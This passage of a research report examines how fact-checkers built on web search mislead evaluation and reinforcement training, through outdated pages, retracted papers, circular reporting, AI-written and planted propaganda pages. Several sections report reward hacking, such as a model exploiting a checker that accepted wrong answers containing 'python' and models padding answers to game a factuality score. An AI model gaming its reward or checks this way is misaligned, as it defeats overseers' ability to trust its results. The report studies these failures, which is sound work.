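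The highest of these figures is doubtful. It comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions published in 2019, and it is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of the changeable answers switched between yes and no in six years. Natural Questions, published the same year, had the lowest figure. Some of the mismatches are probably mistakes in the automated search, since annotators who reviewed a sample found that about 10% of the retrieved answers did not accurately reflect the evidence. The general finding still holds, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

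BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched the current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the old answer key. With the passages, its answers matched the old key 12.2 points more often than the current facts, apparently because the passages were out of date.

### How well models notice outdated evidence

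Checkers often encounter old pages. In tests reported in *HoH* (2025), a benchmark about outdated information, search systems that were good at finding relevant documents also returned outdated ones more than half the time. The outdated documents hurt the models' answers far more than passages that were merely distracting.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured the harm from outdated documents using 317 cases in which official advice or rules had been replaced, in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked a model each question without any documents and kept only the questions it got right. They then added one document with the old answer and counted how often the model changed its answer.

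In medicine, two small open models switched to a wrong answer in 30% and 37% of cases when given an outdated document with no instruction to trust it. When they were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Newer and larger models were also affected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The documents were very short, often just a year and a recommended action, so a real page might have given the models more reason for doubt. The result still matters because models are often instructed to rely on the evidence and not on their memory when checking claims.

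Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates help. They took 50 cases in which official sources showed when the old advice had stopped applying, and gave the models the same old document twice, once with a date when the advice still applied and once with a date when it no longer did. The models changed their answers only a little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger models were almost perfect. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on whether the prompt gave this information in a sentence or a table.

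The researchers conclude that models have trouble using dates. This is partly unfair, because an old document and today's date don't show that anyone has replaced the advice. A doctor with only those two facts might also follow the advice. The experiment does show that a checker needs to know when a statement stopped being valid, and few web pages record this.

Ranking search results by recency as well as relevance gave a smaller benefit. When each question had one current document and two outdated ones, this ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The gain was small when the documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push the old documents to the top.

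Models do much better when they are told which advice is newer, but they still leave out details. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to medical recommendations and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases and gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, but it included everything that had changed in only 77.9%.

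The most common faults included leaving out a condition, such as which patients the advice applies to, or misstating how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment. Qwen3-4B, the small model that the researchers studied most closely, kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. Telling it to prioritize the revised evidence lowered this to 4.3% but did not significantly increase the share of complete answers. Two clinicians reviewed a non-random sample of 300 answers and found that 61 of the 144 incomplete ones were clinically wrong. A checker that judges claims one by one could easily pass such an answer, just as it could pass one that leaves out a viewpoint.

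A rater who judges an older answer by its own date needs to know what the advice was then. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tests models on this with pairs of older and newer guidelines whose recommendations on the same topic directly differ. Zeng and colleagues report that models had difficulty with historical recommendations and gave inconsistent answers for different years, and that letting them search for evidence helped only a little.

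There is less evidence about human judges. For the study by Ahmed and colleagues, two doctoral students labelled 200 of the models' responses as up to date, superseded or unclear. They agreed on 76%, and a third person decided the other 48. The students were judging answers, and neither their labelling nor the clinicians' review measured how often people notice that a page is out of date without being warned, which is what most raters have to do.

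### When the older source is better

Preferring the newest page makes sense for a number that keeps changing, but it doesn't help with the date of the *Prison Break* premiere, which has been fixed since the episode aired on April 4, 2017. A television listing from that week would be better evidence than an article written years later, just as Nixon's service record would be better evidence than a recent biography.

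Later accounts often depend on earlier ones, and each retelling can introduce a mistake. If each writer miscopies a date 2% of the time, the date has about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of still being right after five retellings. The newest page may come after the most retellings. But some later accounts are better than the first reports because their writers went back to the records or corrected an early error. The rater should therefore check where a page got its information before considering its age.

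When a fact changes over time, a rater should check the claim against the page with the most recent facts up to the claim's as-of date, the date at which it must be true. The newest page is the wrong choice for a claim about the past. For example, "By 2022, 32 countries recognised same-sex marriage" remains true, but a rater who compares it with a page giving 38 might reject it. The rater should use a page from the end of 2022.

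Age is an equally poor guide to rules that stay in force until someone replaces them. For four decades, American courts followed *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that told them to defer to federal agencies in certain cases. In 2023 the decision was still a better source on the law than a newer article that misdescribed it. When the court overruled it in 2024, the decision and accurate 2023 articles about it became outdated on the same day. Withdrawn scientific papers cause the same difficulty, because a copy saved before the withdrawal keeps its original date and may not show that the paper was withdrawn.

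## How often sources are wrong, and whether they share their errors

Rules for judging claims differ in how many wrong sources they can tolerate. The any-support rule is safe if wrong pages are so rare that few false claims have one supporting them. A rule that counts sources or adds up their weights can tolerate many more wrong pages if the sources' errors are independent.

If 5% of pages are wrong and their errors are independent, a majority of five pages is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if all the pages took the fact from the same original for one claim in five, the majority is wrong 5% of the time for those claims and about 1.1% of the time overall, almost ten times as often. Reading fifty pages instead of five would barely help, because the claims with a shared original keep the overall error rate at 1% or more.

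### False pages among search results

The best evidence that wrong pages are rare comes from Cattan and colleagues, whose annotators found misinformation in the search results for only five of 458 queries. The queries averaged 9.2 results each, or about 4,200 pages in total. If each of the five queries had one false page, about one page in 840 was false. At that rate, the any-support rule would hardly ever go wrong, even with ten pages per claim.

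Cattan and colleagues think real misinformation is uncommon, especially among the first ten search results, because search engines rank misleading pages lower or block them. They add that most earlier researchers studying misinformation had to create it by altering real texts.

But there are reasons not to take one page in 840 as a general rate. The researchers chose queries likely to produce other kinds of conflict, and they kept to "safe" queries, which may have excluded some subjects that attract false stories. Each query got a single label, so a false page about a contested subject could have been counted under "conflicting opinions" instead. The count also leaves out old pages. Another 62 queries had conflicts due to outdated information, so for about 15% of the queries at least one page was false or out of date.

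The method can also miss errors that sources share. Annotators looked for conflicts among the results they were shown, so a false page was easiest to notice when another page contradicted it. If all ten pages repeated the same mistake, annotators would probably label them "no conflict".

Cattan and colleagues measured how often a search for a question returns a false page, but the relevant rate for a checker that uses the any-support rule is how often a search for a *false claim* returns a page that supports it. That rate is probably higher, because chatbots learn from the web, and some of their false claims must come from the same pages that a search would find. Searching in the claim's own words makes a match more likely still.

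### The answer key of Humanity's Last Exam

Experts can also be wrong or disagree when they write answers in their own fields. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard, mostly academic questions. The same year, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for scientists, compared the test's official biology and chemistry answers with published research. It judged about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

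In *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, Ríos (2025) reports that FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only questions in these subjects, using its own literature-search program and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence.

A contradicting paper does not prove a claim wrong, since the paper itself may be wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) responded to the audit with lower figures in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that describes the test. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers across the whole test and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count as disagreement. The estimates differ partly because each depends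 on a rule for combining evidence. The auditors had to choose such a rule, as does a checker who finds conflicting pages.

Even the lowest of these rates is far above one page in 840, partly because of how the organisers selected the questions. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer in full. The test also admitted only questions that leading models had failed, which Ríos thinks is probably the root cause of the errors. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so this rule favoured questions with wrong answer keys.

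A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answers in the key, and the test keeps only those that models appear to fail. If models appear to fail nearly all of those 50 and really do fail 20% of the other 950, the test keeps about 240 questions. About 21% of them have wrong answers, compared with 5% of the submissions. The exam's error rate is therefore a poor guide to how often experts are wrong in general. It is a better guide to how often sources are wrong when a model disagrees with them, which is when people most want claims checked.

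FutureHouse released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that had passed its checks, and Phan and colleagues started HLE-Rolling, a version of the test they can keep revising. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first assessed each question, its answer and the reasoning behind the answer. Several models then attempted the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

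The share of the test that was wrong may be lower than 73%, because a repair could change the wording or reasoning and leave the answer alone, and the team put questions in the uncertain group if it lacked the expertise to settle them. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was faulty, so the models had often been marked wrong for correct answers. Some of that gain may come from the method, because the team used models' answers to find doubtful questions and suggest repairs. Many of the researchers also work for Alibaba, on the team that makes the Qwen models.

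### Two references for every answer

Specialists supplied the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*, whereas SimpleQA's question writers took theirs from web pages. Each SimpleQA question had at least two reference links, from two different people. This is close to accepting a claim when two sources support it, and errors still got into the dataset.

To build *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google compared the reference pages with what several models found by searching the web. From 1,218 questions, they removed 101 with non-numerical answers, because the question was clearly ambiguous or the sources pointed to different answers. They then removed 44 with numerical answers because the sources were not all within 5% of the official figure, bringing the two groups to 12% of the questions. The number of wrong answers is unknown because the researchers also corrected some answers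 and kept those questions.

This sample is also skewed towards problem questions, because in several earlier steps the researchers had preferred to keep questions that three leading models all got wrong. But the effect of the cleaning suggests that many of the removed questions had been unfair to models. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rose from 54.0 to 56.5 out of 100 after the two removals, and to 58.4 once the researchers accepted a range for numbers. For example, they accept any longitude for Lilongwe from 33.7586 to 33.8022 degrees, since two correct maps can differ by that much.

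Two references are weaker evidence if one depends on the other. The researchers found that established encyclopedias were prominent among the references, and took this as a sign that the sources were credible and varied. Encyclopedias tend to be reliable, but they also draw on each other and on the same standard works, so they can agree on a wrong birth date more often than two unrelated sites would.

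### Answers that rely on retracted papers

Retracted papers are a clearer case of sources that used to look sound. Journals retract, or withdraw, papers because of problems found after publication, such as unreliable data. A retracted paper still fully supports a sentence that accurately reports its findings, so the sentence would pass both an attribution check and the any-support rule.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked each tool for an overview of the subject, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. Depending on the tool, two to eight of the 15 papers appeared in the overviews or lists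 without a warning. The best tool, ChatGPT with GPT-5, answered all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers.

Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't manage this for any of the 15 papers. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that several of the tools rely on databases that aren't regularly updated with retractions. The test was strict, since an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong, and with only 15 papers the differences between tools are imprecise. Newer versions may do better. The result is still a reason to doubt that using a scholarly database makes a checker reliable.

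Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and mentioned the retraction in about 47, so more than a third had no warning. These figures don't measure how often retracted papers affect ordinary answers, because each question gave a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. The retracted paper was therefore the right reply, and the only fault was leaving out the warning. DeepSeek's model relied on a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so the low count doesn't show that it screens out retracted work.

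A checker with no search tool has to rely on what its model learned in training to identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online, to give the models the best chance. They still described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. Even when a model recognised a retraction, the details it gave were usually wrong.

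Having a model read the papers for mistakes doesn't make up for this. Thelwall asked the models to look for clear errors in thousands of articles from eight journals, almost none of which had been retracted. Google's Gemma 3 reported some in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, so a checker that distrusted every paper in which it reported errors would distrust nearly all of them. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found the alleged errors plausible in only two.

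### When several models miss the same thing

Thelwall's results also show how shared errors weaken a vote among the models. The three models recognised 29, 25 and 19 of the 161 retractions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have missed about 98 retractions in common, but they missed 125. All three recognised the same 14 retractions, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

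| Rule for combining the three models | Retractions recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 29 |
| At least two of the three agree | 23 |
| Any one of the three is enough | 36 |
| Any one is enough, if errors had been independent | about 63 |

The models' majority answer did worse than the best model alone, and consulting all three added only seven retractions to the best model's total. Thelwall thinks the models agree because they learned from overlapping data. Another explanation is that a few retractions were much more famous than the rest, so any model would identify them. The models also seem to have often taken the same shortcut, because many replies cited only the lack of any mention of a retraction in the title and abstract. Each of these would weaken a panel of models by making their answers more alike.

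This matters for checkers that use several models as a safeguard, such as the one Hobbs and Hinson built. Requiring the models to agree can't help find problems that they all miss.

### How a mistake acquires independent-looking sources

An error in a paper can reach Wikipedia and, from there, many other pages. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) uses the revision histories of Wikipedia articles to identify two problematic ways that retracted papers come to be cited. An editor may cite a paper before its retraction and nobody updates the article, or an editor may cite it after the retraction without mentioning that it was retracted. Either way, the article then supports the paper's findings in Wikipedia's own words, and a checker that uses only Wikipedia, like the one built by Min and colleagues, has no other source to compare them with.

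An error can even return to Wikipedia with a source attached, which is called circular reporting. In July 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was "also known as the Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. The name stayed in the article for years, and newspapers began to use it, apparently after reading it on Wikipedia or on sites that had copied from it. An editor then cited one of the newspaper articles in the Wikipedia entry as evidence for the name, so a reader who checked the citation would find a reputable newspaper that seemed to confirm it.

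None of the usual checks would have caught this. The cited article contained the name, no page contradicted it, the newspaper was reputable, and each new article added to the evidence for the name. A program that detects copying from shared mistakes would also need more than one odd nickname. The evidence against the name was that nobody had used it before the edit.

The claim also became harder to call false as the name spread, because the coati is "also known as" a Brazilian aardvark if enough people call it one. Repetition doesn't make a birth date or a medical finding true in this way.

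### Pages written by the models themselves

Circular reporting used to need a person to copy a mistake. Now a chatbot can make a mistake, someone can publish its text as an article, and another chatbot or a checker can cite that article.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often chatbots cite AI-written pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment, collected the pages the answers cited, and ran the text through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, with the highest share in answers about the environment. This estimate depends on the detector's accuracy, and it may not apply to other subjects because the questions concerned general knowledge or the United States.

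AI-written pages are not necessarily wrong, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge, and some may be more accurate than human-written ones. For a checker that counts sources, the greater danger is that these pages may share mistakes. Two articles about the coati from the same model may well contain the same error, whereas two people writing separately would probably make different ones. A search for copied wording could miss the connection because neither article copied the other.

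If 16% of pages were AI-written and these were spread evenly across subjects, three or more of any five pages would be AI-written about 3% of the time. The spread is probably uneven, because generated articles can easily fill subjects that few people write about. Allaham and Diakopoulos also cite research in which reputable news sites were more likely than sites with misinformation to block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. When the better sources block these programs, the pages that can still be collected are less reliable on average.

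*RAG Collapse* (2026) reports experiments on what happens when models with a search tool retrieve pages that they wrote themselves. In one experiment, 22% of pairs of answers were paraphrases of each other at the start, and the answers became more alike almost as soon as the sources included a single self-written page. Models cited their own pages more often than the original ones, even when the original pages were also AI-written and the comparison controlled for quality. The wider prediction that the web itself will converge on one perspective comes from simulations and is much less certain.

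These experiments tested models that write answers, and models that check claims may behave differently. But if a checker also favours text like its own, then when it judges a false claim that it wrote itself, a search is more likely to find a page that agrees with the claim, and the checker is more likely to believe that page.

### Planted pages and missing coverage

Some people publish pages specifically to influence what search engines and chatbots return. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that post AI-written lists of the "best" products with their own brand first. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested deliberately harmful pages in controlled experiments. About 19% of the harmful content got through a standard keyword-matching ranker, while rankers based on language models kept more out. The researchers work for the search company Naver,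 and they tested an artificial collection of pages, not the live web.

The best-known dispute about planted pages concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. In 2025 NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sites, reported that leading chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. Academic researchers replied that gaps in reliable coverage explain much of this, because chatbots cite such sites mainly when a question is so narrow that hardly anyone else has written about it. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious, but the two positions are partly compatible, since propagandists would do well to plant pages on subjects that reliable outlets ignore.

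The dispute matters for the any-support rule, which is easiest to defend for obscure claims. If the academics are right, obscure claims are also the ones where a checker is most likely to find only a planted page, and a majority vote gives no protection in that case.

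## What checking errors do to a model trained on the verdicts

In an evaluation, a planted or mistaken page only distorts a model's score, but it can change what the model writes afterwards if the verdicts are used as ratings or rewards to train the model.

### How a wrong page becomes a reward

Suppose a training prompt asks when season 5 of *Prison Break* came out, and the search finds only a page that gives the wrong date, May 30. The checker marks May 30 as supported and the correct date, April 4, as contradicted. The wrong answer earns the higher reward, so training makes it and similar answers more likely. No later step corrects the error, because the date is never compared with anything outside the search results. How far the error spreads depends on how the verdict is used in training.

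When a model is trained on human preferences, a rater who sees the wrong date, May 30, beside a clear supporting passage may choose that answer over one with the right date and a vaguer passage. WebGPT's reward model learned to predict such choices, and its predictions then guided WebGPT's training. One mistaken comparison among thousands probably has little effect on what a reward model learns about *Prison Break*, but repeated mistakes of the same kind do more harm. If raters often accept a confident date with a neat quotation, the reward model will give higher scores to such answers on every subject.

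A program can also produce the preferences for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the better one more likely relative to the other. For one of its comparisons, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* had a model write eight answers to each prompt and used VeriScore to score each answer by its share of supported claims. It paired the two answers with the largest gap in score, as long as their lengths differed by less than 10%. Suppose two answers contain the same ten claims apart from the date. Checked against the wrong page, the May 30 answer scores 10/10 and the other 9/10, so if they form a pair, the model is trained to prefer the wrong date. Choosing pairs by the largest gap makes such errors more likely, because the checker has often overrated the answer with the highest of the eight scores. The pairs also stay the same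 throughout training, so any errors in them remain as the model changes.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from verdicts on the answers it currently writes. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to a prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group,

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose six of eight answers correctly give April 4, two wrongly give May 30, and only the wrong ones earn a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each wrong answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each right one about −0.6. In the next round, three of the eight might give May 30. If all eight eventually do, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the question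 no longer changes the model.

### Constant errors and errors tied to a claim

Some checking errors do little damage in training. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show why with a simple model. Let a be the probability that a checker accepts a false claim and b the probability that it rejects a true one, and assume that both are the same for every claim. The reward is 1 if the checker accepts the claim and 0 if not. A true claim then earns 1 − b on average and a false claim earns a. If R is the reward that a perfect checker would give (1 or 0), one formula covers both cases:

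expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × R.

The first term is the same for all claims, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The factor 1 − a − b is the gap in average reward between true and false claims. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a true claim earns 0.9 on average and a false one 0.2, so the gap is 0.7 instead of 1. This weaker signal still favors true claims as long as a + b is below 1. At exactly 1, the verdicts carry no information about which claims are true, and above 1, false claims earn more than true ones.

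The formula assumes that the checker sometimes accepts May 30 and sometimes rejects it, so the errors tend to cancel out over many answers. But a wrong page causes the same error every time the claim comes up, so a and b differ from claim to claim.

Just after the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage rises from 37 to 38, most pages still give 37. If the checker accepts the outdated figure 95% of the time and the correct one 70% of the time, the outdated claim earns an average reward of 0.95 and the correct one 0.70, so the model learns to prefer the outdated claim. For this fact, the rate of accepting the false claim (a) is 0.95 and the rate of rejecting the true one (b) is 0.30, so their sum is 1.25.

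Average error rates can hide the reversal. The table assumes that 5% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones are about facts like this, and that the checker is right about 90% of the other claims.

| Claims | Share | False claims accepted (a) | True claims rejected (b) | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts | 95% | 10% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Recently changed facts | 5% | 95% | 30% | 1.25 |
| All claims | 100% | 14% | 11% | 0.25 |

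Auditors who pooled all the claims would find a balanced accuracy of about 87% and see no reason to worry, even though the rewards taught the model outdated facts in one claim out of twenty.

A reward gap of 0.25 can change a model's answers a great deal. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. If training ran until it reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the probability of each answer would be its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds of the outdated 37 against the correct 38 would grow by a factor of e^(0.25/β). With β = 0.1 the factor is about 12, and a model that gave the correct figure nine times out of ten before training would give the outdated one 58% of the time. Real training runs stop before that point but move the model in the same direction.

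Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. If errors depend on the content of an answer, the training update has an extra term that pushes the model towards whatever content gets false answers accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, makes a similar distinction. It defines an error as random if, given whether the answer is correct, the error doesn't depend on anything else in the question or the answer. Otherwise the error is systematic, for example when a checker always accepts a certain phrase. A systematic false acceptance is also exploitable if the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

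A checker that relies on a wrong page makes a systematic error, accepting the page's false claim each time the model states it. The model probably states that claim some of the time, because it learned from the same web. Training rewards the claim only on questions about that fact, whereas a phrase that fools the checker on every question can take over all the model's answers. The model is therefore likely to end up with scattered wrong facts, which are harder to notice than a collapse of all its answers.

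### Rewarding an answer that no page contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), the clearest example of turning search results into rewards for factual answers. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise. The checker compares the whole answer with the passages in one step instead of splitting it into claims, which made checking two to four times faster than with a VeriScore reward.

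The training prompts came from logs of real conversations with OpenAI models. For each prompt, a program searched Google using the logged reply, saved up to ten pages, and dropped the prompt if it had fewer than three. During training, the checker read the eight saved passages most similar to each new answer. The paper calls the logged reply the "ground-truth response", but the selection step tested only whether it contained checkable facts, not whether they were right. If the reply gave May 30, the search probably favoured pages with that date. The saved pages stayed the same throughout training, which made up to four passes through the prompts, with eight answers per prompt in each pass. One wrong page could therefore influence the verdict on as many as 32 answers to the same question.

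The model has some influence over the evidence because the wording of its answer determines which saved passages the checker reads, although it doesn't choose its own references the way WebGPT does.

The invented answer about *Prison Break* from the start of this report shows how the rule treats unsupported claims. It gave May 30 as the premiere date, nine episodes, and a bigger audience than season 4. With both pages saved, the answer scores 0, because one page puts the premiere on April 4. Changing the date to April 4 may not help, because the other page gives May 30. Removing the date raises the score to 1, although no page has any information about audiences, because the checker's instructions explicitly give full marks to information that is missing from the passages but doesn't contradict them. Invented claims therefore pass when nobody has written about the subject, and when sources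 conflict, the safest answer avoids the subject.

Rewarding only answers with no contradicted claims also favours short answers. If each claim has a 3% chance of meeting a contradicting passage, an answer with 30 claims earns the reward 40% of the time (0.97^30) and one with 14 claims 65% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the claims or the passages are wrong, so a wrong page may make the model say less instead of teaching it a false fact. "I don't know" contradicts nothing and always earns 1, so a model that only maximised the reward would never answer a question. The penalty for moving away from the original model keeps it answering. When the researchers set that penalty too low, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers.

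### Binary rewards against a VeriScore reward

The paper compares Binary RAR with DPO and with reinforcement learning on a continuous VeriScore reward. The table shows the results for the open model Qwen3-8B. The first four columns of figures are percentages of wrong claims or answers, so lower is better. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge the general quality of answers. Higher is better there.

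| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The paper gives the original model's hallucination rate in long answers as 76.2% in its introduction and 61.9% in its results. The first figure covers only biographies. The second is the average of biographies and WildHallucination, a set of prompts about other people, places and things, so it is the right one for long answers in general. Binary RAR lowered this average to 37.5%, and the VeriScore reward lowered it to 40.6%. The difference between the two rewards comes almost entirely from biographies.

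On short questions, Binary RAR's lead is larger because the model learned to reply that it didn't know. It did so on 55% of the questions in PopQA, a trivia set, and 28% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers made it answer everything, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA, 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA), so it had apparently learned when to decline without gaining or losing many facts. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

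The VeriScore reward made answers worse in other ways. Because it rewards the share of claims that are supported, a model can raise its score with true but irrelevant facts or with statements too general to be wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), from researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, found the same weakness when it used a factuality score alone as the reward, so it also rewarded detail and relevance. The model's hallucination rate then fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six tests, with 23% more detail and no loss of helpfulness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes its own VeriScore reward without these additions, so it may have beaten a weaker version of that reward. Its training runs with VeriScore were also half as long, because longer ones damaged other abilities.

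The claim that Binary RAR leaves general abilities intact also calls for some caution, because the researchers stopped training if a model lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, and then used the same ten tests to show that it had kept those abilities.

### Does the evaluation share the reward's blind spots?

The researchers judged long answers with different models from OpenAI and a stricter rule, which counts a claim as wrong unless a retrieved passage supports it. The reward did not directly target unsupported claims, so the fall in them is a real result. Claims that no page supports and claims that a page contradicts probably both come from the model's weakest memories, so a more cautious model drops both kinds.

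However, the evaluation also relies on retrieved documents and a language model that reads them, and neither step tests whether a document is right or current. If a model learned an outdated fact from an old page and the evaluation used a similar page, the claim would count as correct. The results on PopQA and GPQA are better evidence, because the researchers marked those answers against answer keys instead of search results. Answer keys also have errors and go out of date, but the reward didn't depend on them.

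None of these tests measures accuracy separately for facts that have changed or on which sources disagree. If a model became more accurate on settled facts and less accurate on the few that had changed, the averages would still improve.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences and rewards each one that the retrieved evidence entails, as well as the final answer. This gives the model more detailed feedback, but a wrong page can also affect the reward in more places. *TruthRL* (2025), which trains models on knowledge questions, found that the quality of the checker mattered as much as the design of the reward. In one setting, the model hardly ever hallucinated, but its overall truthfulness score was negative because it gave so few meaningful answers.

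### Experiments that control the errors

To measure how checking errors affect training, researchers need to know which verdicts are wrong. This is much easier to determine in mathematics and programming than for claims about the world, and most of the controlled experiments are in those two fields. In Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 of the 46 studies that train a model use some version of Qwen.

Models can tolerate many random errors. In one study in the review, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still went from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. But a Llama model of similar size saw its score collapse when 30% were reversed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a small model to write Python programs and reversed correct verdicts at random. With 1 − a − b fixed at 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of the problems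 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% without errors. So false acceptances seem to be somewhat worse than the simple formula predicts.

Exploitable errors do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic with a checker that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". The model solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the checker accepted these wrong answers only half the time, the model didn't exploit the error.

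For a model trained on the verdicts, a wrong web page is most like a wrong reference answer. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats faults in the checking program as mostly fixable and wrong reference answers as the lasting problem. When the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points if 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points if all of them were.

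*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied errors that occur naturally, and preregistered its main analyses, fixing them before the data were collected. Zhang trained copies of the same small model to write programs, which earned a reward if they passed a set of tests. Each of the 250 training tasks came with about three original tests, and another project had written about a hundred more. Zhang trained the model in two ways, using the original tests for rewards in one and the additional tests in the other, with five runs of 400 steps each. Some wrong programs pass the original tests, and the same ones pass every time, much as a wrong page keeps supporting the same claim.

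Training with the weaker tests raised the model's reward by 8.4 points but made little difference to its ability. On new tasks, the model trained with the additional tests scored 0.2 points higher, and Zhang's analysis put the likely upper limit of that difference at 0.75. The share of rewards for wrong programs did not grow over the 400 steps. It also stayed flat in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the analysis was too weak to rule out growth in one of them. The models had usually produced the same wrong outputs before any training, so Zhang concludes that the rewards selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

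This is somewhat reassuring about wrong pages, but it may not carry over directly. The weaker tests mostly accept right programs too, so a right and a wrong program in the same group earn the same reward and training favours neither. The any-support rule has a similar effect when some page supports each of two dates. A rule that penalises contradiction can reward the wrong date and reject the right one, pushing the model towards the error. Some of Zhang's groups had this pressure too. In 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed, all the passing programs were wrong, and the share of wrong programs still did not grow. But wrong programs vary, and in the task with the most of them, all 55 were different. A wrong date is the same each time, so repeated rewards keep reinforcing the same answer.

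Success on new tasks is also a less useful measure when a model is trained on facts. Learning to solve one programming problem helps a model solve others, so a few mistaken rewards matter little if the rest teach a sound method. Learning when the *Titanic* set sail doesn't help it date *Prison Break*, and a reward for the wrong date is harmful even if the model does well on everything else.

The table shows what each of these works trained models to do, and which part of the reward it tested.

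| Work | Training task | What the researchers tested |
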